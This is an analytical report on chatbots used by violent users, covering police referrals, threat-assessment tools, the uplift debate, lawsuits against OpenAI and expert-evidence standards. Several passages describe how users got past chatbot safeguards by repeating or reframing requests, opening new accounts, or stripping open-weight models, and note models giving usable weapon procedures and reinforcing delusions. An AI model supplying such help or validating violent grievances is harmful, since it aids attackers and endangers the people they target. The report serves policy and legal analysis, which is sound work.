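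### The case for reporting less, and the case for reporting more

OpenAI has argued that over-enforcement causes harm of its own, such as distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. A December case in South Korea illustrates this risk. A man in his 40s, angry at Claude's answers, had threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the FBI, which alerted the Korean police. Officers searched his apartment, found no explosives and decided that he posed no danger. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. Freedom Bunker reports that a police special forces unit stood by during the search.

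Whether that referral was a mistake is debatable, because the police could search the apartment and Anthropic couldn't. But users can end up with a criminal record for what they wrote even if officers decide that they are harmless. Korean police were still considering whether they could charge the man. The Florida woman told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, and she faces a felony charge under a law that covers written threats of a mass shooting.

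Referrals may also discourage people from seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may be less willing to describe them to a chatbot after reading about these arrests. The chatbot then can't calm the person or suggest support, and the provider misses a warning sign. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because chat logs don't show who decided against writing.

The main argument for reporting more users is that a single missed case could end in an attack. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that OpenAI had "tragically missed the mark". He called the company's promised changes "cold comfort" to those affected, according to The Logic. OpenAI's investigators had wanted more referrals months earlier, and their view deserves weight because they had read the conversations. Some referrals also involve a threat to a particular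 person. Tom's Hardware reported that a Florida man wrote to ChatGPT in March about killing his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in August he pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill.

Privacy law doesn't necessarily prevent companies from reporting users to police. Sharon Bauer, a digital privacy expert quoted by Seek Your Sounds, says Canada rarely allows companies to disclose personal information without consent, but makes an exception for an imminent risk of serious bodily harm. She also sees a "fine line" between protecting privacy and protecting safety.

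The objections to over-reporting are strongest when a company acts on an automated flag or a single angry sentence, and much weaker when trained reviewers have read the whole conversation and believe the person may kill someone. They also depend heavily on what the police do next, because a conversation at the door does far less damage than a search or weeks in jail. If the user is a teenager, the company can also tell a parent. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teen's account over violence.

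Companies may be quicker to report threats against themselves than threats against other people. In both the San Francisco and the Korean cases, the threat was against Anthropic. Any business would report a threat to kill its staff, and should, so these cases don't show whether a company would act as readily when the possible victims are strangers.

### Laws on referral

Eby has called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and Canada's Bill C-34 would partly provide them. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that when a user expresses an intention to hurt others, chatbot services would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to support from a human. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about a user who may kill or seriously harm someone. Guidelines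 are weaker than a fixed duty to report, but they would give companies a common standard. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* adds that services would have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, which would address Brinsa's complaint.

The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The worry is reasonable, since a company unsure of its duties will usually prefer an unnecessary report to a fine. Clear guidelines would reduce the problem, and the bill would require the regulator to consider users' freedom of expression when writing them.

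Two US state laws signed in 2026 focus on self-harm. California's SB 1119 requires companion chatbots that admit children to have a crisis protocol, with certain actions required if there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Colorado's HB26-1263, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require platforms to report how often a chatbot flags suicidal or self-harming behaviour, according to EIN Presswire's *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*. A similar requirement for threats against others would provide one of the counts that OpenAI and Anthropic leave out.

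## What specialists in threats, terrorism and AI conclude

Chat logs and test scores need expert interpretation. Threat assessors judge whether a particular person is likely to attack, terrorism scholars study whether a tool makes attacks easier, and AI researchers can explain what a safeguard might have caught. Any of these specialists can be wrong. Researchers have published figures on how often threat assessors agree with one another and how well their tools distinguish attackers from other people.

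### How threat assessors work

Threat assessors, who include police officers, psychologists and psychiatrists, try to work out whether someone is moving towards violence and how to stop them. They usually give more weight to behaviour than to words. They look for fixation, a preoccupation with a grievance or target that crowds out the rest of a person's life, and for preparation, such as studying a location or practising with a weapon. They also check whether the person can get a weapon or is suicidal, as many mass shooters are.

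Making a threat is different from posing one. Police believed that the South Korean man who threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters didn't pose a threat. Other people prepare an attack without threatening anyone. A moderation system that looks mainly for threatening language will tend to flag people who are venting and miss those who are quietly preparing an attack.

The chats of Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of the Florida State University shooting, contain many of the signs that assessors look for. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) describes more than 6,600 messages over 12 months, including many about coursework, games and sport. A year before the attack, Ikner asked whether a notorious bombing was justified. He often wrote about suicide, and three months before the attack he called himself an "incel" (involuntary celibate). A month before,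 he imagined a deadly car crash and asked how many people had died in past massacres. On the morning of the shooting, he asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings over nearly three hours, and uploaded pictures of a pistol and ammunition.

OpenAI had more time to notice him in those three hours than in the three minutes between his last question and the first shot, though the signs are clearer in hindsight.

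### How often assessors agree

Many assessors use structured professional judgement, in which a checklist tells them what to consider and they make the final decision themselves. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of six tools, five of which work this way. The usual measure of agreement between assessors is kappa:

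kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means assessors agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The table gives results for three of the tools. The studies used slightly different versions of kappa.

| Tool | Who assessed | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP-18 | Two experts | 22 | 0.90 |
| TRAP-18 | A researcher and a graduate student | 58 | 0.76 |
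| ERG22+ | Two experienced researchers | 50 | 0.93 |
| ERG22+ | 33 trained practitioners | 2 | 0.47 and 0.59 |
| Der Screener – Islamismus | Eight practitioners | 6 | 0.80 |

If chance would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.93 means assessors agree about 97% of the time, and 0.47 means about 74%. On the case where the ERG22+ practitioners agreed least, the less experienced ones had a kappa of 0.29.

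The practitioners assessed only two cases, so their figures are rough. But their figures are probably a better guide to everyday work than the researchers', because the researchers had used the tool for years. Annotators who labelled ambiguous prompts as safe or harmful agreed at a similar level, 0.55. A single assessor's view of a difficult case therefore deserves some caution, even if the assessor is trained and has a good checklist.

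### How accurate the tools are

TRAP-18, the most studied of these tools, lists 18 indicators for people who may carry out an ideologically motivated attack alone. Eight are warning behaviours that suggest an attack may be near, such as fixation or a direct threat, and ten are longer-term characteristics. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues combined four studies and found a correlation of 0.62 between the number of indicators present and whether the person had committed extremist violence. That would be well above the correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5 for established tools that predict other kinds of violence. One of those tools, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, ranks a violent person above a non-violent one in about 74% of pairs.

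The TRAP-18 figure is open to doubt, partly because the four studies covered only 44 to 80 people each and their separate correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. The highest came from a study in which only two people had been violent. More importantly, every study was retrospective, so the outcome was already known when researchers scored the cases. A researcher who knows that someone went on to kill may read an ambiguous remark as a warning. The review found no study that scored people first and waited to see who attacked.

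The correlation of 0.62 also comes from counting indicators, which MHS, the publisher of TRAP-18, tells assessors not to do to determine a level of risk. Assessors are supposed to weigh the indicators and reach their own judgement, so the correlation doesn't measure how often their final judgements are right.

A TRAP-18 researcher writes in Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence* that TRAP-18 is the most scientifically validated tool for people suspected of terrorist activity and has promising predictive validity. It is the most studied tool, covered by 13 of the 20 studies that Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues reviewed, but the claim about prediction goes too far without a study that followed people forward in time. The reviewers concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending one tool over another, though they consider the tools useful checklists. They searched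 for studies published up to the end of 2021, so they may have missed more recent work.

None of the studies included children or adolescents, but several users in the chatbot cases were teenagers. The tools may also be weak at assessing school attacks. The British IVP guidance, another of the six tools, did little better than chance at identifying violent outcomes among school shooters.

Reviewers at an AI company also have to work mainly from text. In research covered by the review, Kupper and Meloy searched the manifestos of 30 lone actors who had planned or committed attacks, and found an average of 4.5 of the eight TRAP-18 warning behaviours. So writing can contain a good deal of evidence, at least when someone sets out to explain an attack. But when Brugh and colleagues used public sources such as news reports, they couldn't score about half of the 18 indicators in a typical case. A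 chat history is more private than a news report, but it may not show whether the user owns a gun or has frightened a classmate.

### Chatbots in assessors' cases

In April 2026, several threat assessors told Mother Jones that they were seeing more high-risk cases involving chatbots. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, described "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation and can now develop a plan within minutes that they couldn't have put together alone. Another assessor, with psychiatric expertise, had seen about half a dozen recent cases. He said that getting technical information made insecure people feel powerful, and that chatbots could reinforce a delusion by repeating the user's ideas back.

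Ringrose spoke on the record but in general terms. The assessor with psychiatric expertise was anonymous and drew on confidential investigations, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or how much the chatbot mattered in each. Assessors also see only people whom somebody has reported, so their cases can't show how often chatbot users become dangerous.

One criminal case offers some support. A Pittsburgh man pleaded guilty in March to stalking and violently threatening 11 women, and according to court documents he had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. But nobody can tell what he would have done without it.

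One leading practitioner cautioned that such cases don't necessarily prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. Someone already drawn to violence may also be more likely to spend months discussing it with a chatbot. In that case, attackers would have long, disturbing chat histories even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

In Mother Jones' *ChatGPT gave me chilling advice—as I simulated planning a mass shooting* (2026), an anonymous assessor with decades of casework called ChatGPT's safeguards sporadic at best after reviewing a reporter's 20-minute test from that April. He said that young mass shooters in particular often have mixed feelings about killing and dying. A good reply would ask what was wrong, show concern and urge the person to tell someone. ChatGPT's refusals in the test mostly repeated general language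 about safety. A developer's test would probably pass those refusals because they gave no help, but the assessor thought they would do little to stop an attacker.

Ikner's chats suggest that kinder replies may not be enough either. ChatGPT often responded to his despair with sympathy and suggested crisis lines, but Mother Jones found little sign in his later messages that these replies had helped. This is one case with a terrible outcome, and similar replies may have helped other users who never made the news.

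### The dispute over uplift

Specialists disagree about whether a chatbot helps an attacker much more than public sources do. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that some terrorism scholars consider terrorists' use of AI experimental and its danger overstated, while other researchers see AI as a "force multiplier" that already helps with recruitment and planning.

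Three security scholars at Coventry University, writing in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel in May 2026, accept that chatbots can speed up propaganda and research on targets but see little evidence that they give terrorists new abilities. Terrorists could already study a target from a laptop, and chatbots make mistakes. Attackers also tend to choose cheap, reliable methods such as knives and vehicles. Chemical and biological weapons are hard to make and use, and al-Qaeda spent years researching them without developing a serious capability.

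The scholars also point out that after 2001, political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and later of devastating cyberattacks, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They argue that time spent on imagined disasters leaves less for dealing with more likely attacks.

Adam Hadley, executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and hard to detect, they should like an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, which they can run without any provider watching.

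His organisation's comparison with web searches also tested the claim that chatbots only repeat public information. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable procedures. This is good evidence against the claim, but each model had many chances to produce such an answer, and accurate instructions don't give the reader the skill or materials to follow them.

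Hadley also argues that over a long exchange a chatbot can refine a plan, correct misunderstandings and weaken a person's hesitation, whereas sceptics imagine a single decisive disclosure. His argument fits what the threat assessors described, but his benchmark can't test it because it sent each model one question at a time. The Christchurch Call Foundation's work may be more relevant. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the foundation has tested 11 chatbots to see what happens when a user brings them a grievance.

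Other analysts take a middle position. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, who studied the Islamic State's use of technology, find that AI makes likely scenarios such as operational planning only moderately more severe, but that small gains in efficiency can compound.

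The disagreement is partly about who the attacker is. The sceptics' strongest evidence concerns organisations, which have their own manuals, trainers and experienced members. The people in the court cases were mostly young and acting alone, and a chatbot may help more when someone has nobody else to ask. Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases, linked to over 70 deaths, in which AI assisted with terrorism, extremism or mass violence. The count is evidence that such use is not mostly hypothetical, but it doesn't show that any of the victims would have survived if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

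OpenAI has defended ChatGPT's answers to Ikner as public information, but its recent policy is less consistent with that argument, because the company evidently thinks some public information is worth withholding. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, even when that detail is available on other websites. Bot Mutiny reports that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking.

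### Technical limits and company choices

Critics of the companies say that most misses are avoidable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate writes, in a summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, "The guardrails exist. Most companies are choosing not to use them." Former safety leads at chatbot companies made a similar argument to CNN, blaming the rush to release products and the cost of testing. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, said companies face "a penalty" if they test thoroughly, which is plausible because a competitor that tests less can release its product sooner.

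Former employees know how these companies make decisions, but they may not know what has changed since they left. The test results are stronger evidence. In the Center's test, Claude discouraged the would-be attacker far more often than the other nine chatbots. All ten were commercial products on sale at the same time, so the others could probably have done much better. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards took far longer to break on biology than on other harmful subjects, which also suggests that safeguards are strongest where developers put in the most work.

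However, stricter safeguards against violence would also block many harmless questions about knives or public buildings. A company that chooses to allow more of these questions may have a good reason.

AI safety researchers also have strong evidence of technical limits, because the UK institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a way to stop users from removing an open-weight model's safeguards. More spending could make evasion slower and rarer but probably couldn't prevent it altogether.

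The reporter's test of ChatGPT, described in Mother Jones, is a smaller example. The chatbot resisted on one account, then helped with similar requests on a new account that took about a minute to set up. Later in the same conversation, it began refusing again. This looks more like a rule that the model applied unreliably than a decision by OpenAI to allow such questions, because in that case ChatGPT should have answered them throughout. OpenAI did, however, choose to release a model with that weakness.

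Reporting users to the police is much more clearly a matter of choice, as the disagreement Mint described between OpenAI's investigators and lawyers shows. The lawyers argued for privacy, but Tim Marple, a former member of the investigations team, explains the company's caution differently. He told The New York Times that reporting forces OpenAI to reveal how its product may be making threats worse, according to SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026). He may be right, but the recent rise in OpenAI's referrals suggests that any such reluctance has weakened.

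Marple thinks the police should decide whether a threat is credible. He suggests that AI companies file suspicious activity reports with federal investigators, as banks do. The decision would then be made by people who can check for weapons and earlier incidents, but the reports could overwhelm them. In the invented example of a service with 100 million users, the police would receive about 100,000 automated flags instead of about 1,070 reports that a reviewer had checked.

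### Common ground

Few of these specialists would judge how dangerous someone is from a chat log alone. Mother Jones says that even Ikner's year of messages leaves out much of what led to the attack, and Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues advise against basing important security decisions on a risk tool alone. Fortune (2026) notes that even mental health professionals find violence hard to predict, and that the moderators who review flagged chats are not clinicians. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police and OpenAI each had part of the relevant information, and an assessor would have wanted both parts.

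Specialists also widely agree that chatbots can make some kinds of planning faster and that users can get around the safeguards. The Coventry scholars accept both points but doubt that terrorism will change much as a result. The threat assessors are alarmed by what they see in their cases, but they don't claim that a chatbot turns an otherwise peaceful person into a killer.

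## What an expert witness could tell a court

Before a jury can hear a specialist's opinion on a chatbot's safeguards, a judge must decide whether it is reliable enough. The main suits over attacks planned with a chatbot have not reached that stage, because OpenAI is still arguing that they shouldn't go ahead.

### The lawsuits in December 2026

The largest group of suits concerns Tumbler Ridge. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports 41 suits by victims' relatives, survivors, the British Columbia government and the local school district. Judge Corley, who ordered the chat records unsealed, is handling all of them in federal court in California.

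In September OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the police officers, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are there, where a California court cannot subpoena them. Corley will hear the motion on December 17. If she grants it, the plaintiffs would probably have to start again in Canada, under Canadian rules on expert evidence.

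On November 18 OpenAI also disputed the claims themselves, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, that ChatGPT is an online service and so can't be a defective product, and that the company had no duty to tell the police. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the attack, had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is dangerous. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports the company's reply that it shouldn't have to meet a therapist's standard.

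California's courts created the therapist's duty in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). A later statute limits liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. This may be why OpenAI also told the court that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. Even if Corley accepted the comparison with a therapist, OpenAI could argue that it had no identifiable victim to protect.

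OpenAI has made similar arguments in the Florida State University suits, which are in federal court in Florida. In September it denied any duty to warn, according to Law360. In October it added that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot company isn't liable when someone else uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and Mathur-Ashton reported on November 25 that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too. One victim's widow has replied that free speech doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

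The plaintiffs' best precedent is Garcia v. Character Technologies, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, also in a Florida federal court, refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that she also treated the chatbot as a product under Florida law. Her ruling helps the Florida State University plaintiffs most, because their claims arise in the same state. But she ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and other trial judges don't have to follow her. She also declined to send the question to an appeals court immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). *US suits against OpenAI over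 Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) still described the speech question as unsettled in US courts.

Garcia also did not involve a third party's crime between the chatbot and the death. The suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, do. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside a state suit by his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He decided only that the two suits were different enough for both to proceed, but his reason is useful for experts. He wrote that whether a chatbot's design led a user to kill someone else is not necessarily the same question as whether it led him to kill himself.

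The rulings on these motions will determine what an expert can usefully discuss. If ChatGPT isn't a product, testimony about a safer design loses much of its purpose. If OpenAI had no duty to warn, expert testimony on referral criteria is unnecessary. A ruling that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies might still leave room for claims about how OpenAI handled the first Tumbler Ridge account, because banning a user without calling the police is conduct by the company's staff.

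Florida's attorney general has brought a different kind of case, under consumer protection law. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attorney general filed a motion in September asking a state court to stop OpenAI from marketing ChatGPT as "safe, reliable, or accurate". Expert testimony on miss rates could be relevant there even without proof that the chatbot caused an attack.

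### The experts so far

As of December 5, 2026, no expert on AI moderation is publicly known to have filed a report or testified in a lawsuit over violence, though one may have done so under seal. The parties usually exchange expert reports after the court decides whether to dismiss the case, so there are probably not many yet.

Florida's motion cites testimony by Mitchell Prinstein, a psychologist, to support its claims about children. He could help a court understand how teenagers respond to a chatbot, but how often a classifier misses a threat is a different subject. Being a prominent AI researcher doesn't entitle a witness to testify about every danger AI poses either. In Musk v. OpenAI, the judge limited the testimony of Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety.

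The 2026 social media trials, where experts gave evidence on moderation, are a closer but imperfect comparison, because those platforms mostly moderate what users post. A chatbot company also has to answer for text its own model generated.

### What a judge asks of an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University suits. The side offering the expert has to show that it is more likely than not that:

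- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not". Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight, letting the jury hear a doubtful opinion and decide how much to trust it. The amendment clarified that the judge must first decide whether the opinion is reliable.

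Federal courts judge an expert's method by factors from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They ask whether the method can be and has been tested, what its known or potential error rate is, whether other specialists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. The Supreme Court later extended this approach to technical experts and allowed judges to reject an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

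California's state courts, where Doe v. OpenAI is pending, follow Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012). A judge there excludes an expert's opinion if it rests on material that an expert can't reasonably rely on, if the material doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. In Sargon, a small maker of dental implants claimed lost profits of up to $1 billion. Its expert reached that figure by comparing the company with the leaders of the world market. An expert who applied a free guard model's miss rate to ChatGPT would be making a similar mistake.

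An expert also can't use an opinion to introduce unproven facts. California bars experts from presenting case-specific hearsay as true. Federal courts let experts rely on material that others in their field reasonably use, but generally don't let them use their testimony to put that material before the jury. The magazine excerpts from Van Rootselaar's chats are therefore a weak basis for testimony, and the logs would be a much better one.

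### Benchmarks, audits, new tests and automated graders

The table applies the Daubert factors to four kinds of evidence an expert might bring. Sargon sets out no fixed list of factors, but a California judge would probably ask many of the same questions.

| Factor | Public benchmark | Outside audit | New test run for the case | Grading by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Anyone with the prompts and the model can repeat it | Hard to repeat if the auditor withholds the prompts | The other side can repeat it if it gets the prompts, settings and replies | The expert can compare its grades with human ones |
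| Error rate | Chance error is easy to calculate, label errors less so | Chance error is calculable if there are enough trials | The expert can measure both | Measurable, but it changes with the subject and the rubric |
| Review | Often published, sometimes peer reviewed | Usually only the auditor's own checks | None before the case | Researchers have studied the method, but probably not this grader on this task |
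| Standards | Fixed prompts and labels, but varying thresholds | The auditor's own scoring rules | The expert has to write them before running the test | A written rubric, which a model update can make it apply differently |
| Acceptance | Good for comparing classifiers, poor for estimating live misses | Good for showing that a failure is possible | Depends on the design | Common in AI research, usually with human checks |

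Under Daubert, the error rate is how often the expert's method gives a wrong answer. It is easily confused with the classifier's error rate, which is what a benchmark measures. If a classifier misses 30% of the harmful prompts in a test set, and 5% of the labels are wrong, the 30% is the expert's finding and the 5% is one source of error in the method. A test can therefore be reliable even when it finds a high miss rate.

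Public benchmarks satisfy most of the factors but tend to fail on relevance to the case. They can show that one guard model misses more than another. They don't show what OpenAI's system missed in 2025 without evidence that the company used a similar classifier, at a similar threshold, on similar messages. An audit such as the GAO's is more relevant because it tested actual products, but it gives no failure rate.

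A new test is the best option if the expert can get the right model. Courts tend to be more suspicious of research that someone did for a lawsuit, so the expert should write down the scoring rules and the number of trials before seeing any replies. The test should also include harmless conversations that end in the same questions, which CCDH's study lacked. The sample doesn't have to be enormous. To estimate a failure rate of about 10% to within three percentage points at 95% confidence, the expert needs:

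n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384 independent prompts

To replay a real conversation, the expert has to supply the original history, including any saved memories and hidden instructions, because a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. The model should write only the reply in dispute. Since chatbots generate text partly at random, a single replay shows very little. If the model answered a request in 30 of 100 replays, the expert could say that it answers about 30% of the time, with a margin of nine points either way, but would be wrong to say simply that it "refuses" or "allows" the request.

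With thousands of replies to grade, an expert will probably want a language model to do most of the work. Human graders should check a random sample to find out how often it errs, and the expert can then correct the result:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful replies, wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones, and marks 14% of all replies as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 10.6%. The correction matters most when harmful replies are rare. If only 1% of replies were really harmful, the same grader would flag nearly 6%, and a plaintiff's expert who didn't correct for this would overstate the rate about sixfold.

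Jurors may also distrust an expert who relies on AI. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report. An expert can more easily defend using a model to grade replies under a published rubric than using it to write opinions. But in a case against OpenAI, either side's expert should expect to be asked why a chatbot is reliable enough to grade the evidence when the parties are disputing its reliability.

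### Classifier scores and proposed Rule 707

Raine v. OpenAI, a suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, shows how lawyers can use moderation scores. His family alleges that OpenAI's moderation technology flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. A photo he sent on the day he died allegedly scored 0%.

The family's lawyers can speak of 377 warnings, while OpenAI's can say that only 23 messages scored above 90%, because the two counts apply different thresholds to the same record. An expert would first need to find out which threshold OpenAI used at the time and what happened to a message that crossed it. The expert would also ask whether OpenAI's systems recorded these scores during the conversations or somebody produced them later by running the messages through the public moderation service. Later scores could show what the technology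 was able to detect, but not what information OpenAI had during the conversations.

This distinction affects how reliable the scores have to be. The classifier's accuracy is central if a plaintiff offers a stored score to prove that a message was dangerous. It hardly matters if the plaintiff offers the score to prove that the company had a warning, because even a mistaken score gives notice.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 applies when an expert relies on AI output. Furman writes that it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the output without an expert, for instance through an employee who pressed a button and has no idea how the system works. The advisory committee on evidence rules, which he chairs, proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same reliability requirements to output offered without an expert.

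The rule is a long way from taking effect. The committee published it for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee's redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the output, and would require the party offering the output to give notice. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes plans for an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

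For now, a careful lawyer would present classifier scores through an expert anyway. Experts cost money, and some critics of Rule 707 worried that requiring them would favour the richer side, which in these suits is usually the AI company.

### Whether the company could have foreseen the attack

An expert can explain which warning signs a system detected and what the field knew at the time. Judges generally don't let experts tell the jury what a company's executives were thinking, or that the company was negligent.

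For the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, the best expert opinion would concern the first account. OpenAI's software flagged it, people read it, and the company considered it serious enough to ban. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed it thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, and that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told OPB it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. An expert shouldn't take a side in that dispute, but could testify more narrowly that by June 2025 the detection system had worked and the company had a specific person's messages to assess.

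On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers would ask how many other accounts its staff had banned for similar content, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. The plaintiffs' expert probably couldn't answer without OpenAI's records, and nearly all of those users may have been harmless.

OpenAI's expert would build on that point. The company says the account averaged about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 and about three a day from November, and that the school never came up. The plaintiffs' lawyers could reply that someone who has settled on a plan may have less to ask, and that a violent user can be dangerous without naming a target. They would also want to know what OpenAI is counting, because the province and the school district have referred to more than 29,000 messages, nearly three times OpenAI's figure. An expert would look careless if they hadn't checked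 the reason for the difference, which may be that one count includes ChatGPT's replies or covers a longer period.

Foreseeability is harder to show for the Florida State University shooting, because nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI looked at Phoenix Ikner's account beforehand. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, alleges that the design itself created an "obvious and foreseeable risk" (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Their expert could point out that the Las Vegas bomber had used ChatGPT three months earlier. But the expert couldn't use the tests by CCDH, Tech Against Terrorism or the GAO to show what OpenAI knew in April 2025, because all three came later. None of them had published results before the Tumbler Ridge attack in February 2026 either.

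### Whether a safer design was feasible

Orlando Weekly quotes the Chabba family's claim that either ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or OpenAI never designed it to. To support this, an expert would need to identify a specific alternative available at the time, such as a classifier that processes several conversations together, and show that it would probably have caught these messages.

Claude's results in the CCDH test help plaintiffs because a competing product handled the same questions far more safely than ChatGPT. OpenAI's lawyers would point out that the test questions came in one conversation, while Ikner's were spread over a year, and that the test took place months after he acted. They would also ask how often Claude refused harmless users, which would require a separate test.

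An expert could give a much better demonstration by running the alternative system on both the actual chat logs and a large sample of ordinary conversations, and reporting both results. Catching Ikner's messages would be impressive if the system flagged one harmless account in 100,000, but nearly worthless if it flagged one in 50. If the expert reported only that the system caught Ikner's messages, the other side could present the rate of false alarms.

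OpenAI's expert could correctly say that no known safeguard stops every determined user and that stricter ones inconvenience novelists, hunters and reporters. But the plaintiffs don't need to show that a perfect safeguard was possible. Their lawyers would ask whether a better one would have helped in this conversation, where the user sometimes only had to ask again to get past a refusal.

Federal Rule 407 limits how plaintiffs can use OpenAI's later improvements, because it bars them from proving negligence or a defect with safety measures that a company adopted after an injury. A judge can admit such measures to show that a precaution was feasible, but only if the company disputes that. OpenAI's expert should therefore be careful about testifying that ChatGPT couldn't have combined warning signs from separate conversations, because the plaintiffs could then try to tell the jury that it now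 does. Lawyers will probably argue over whether the rule excludes O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the first account under its new criteria.

### Whether the user got around the safeguards

OpenAI has already tried this defence in Raine. According to Shafaq News' *Chatbot suicide suit*, the company argued that the teenager had circumvented built-in protections and that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who also represents Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using the system "in the very way it was programmed to act".

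An expert can distinguish between the kinds of behaviour that the word "circumvent" covers. Repeating a request takes no skill or deception, and calling it hypothetical takes a few words. A technical jailbreak can take an expert hours, and opening a new account after a ban breaks an explicit rule. According to Mother Jones, Van Rootselaar did all of these except the technical jailbreak.

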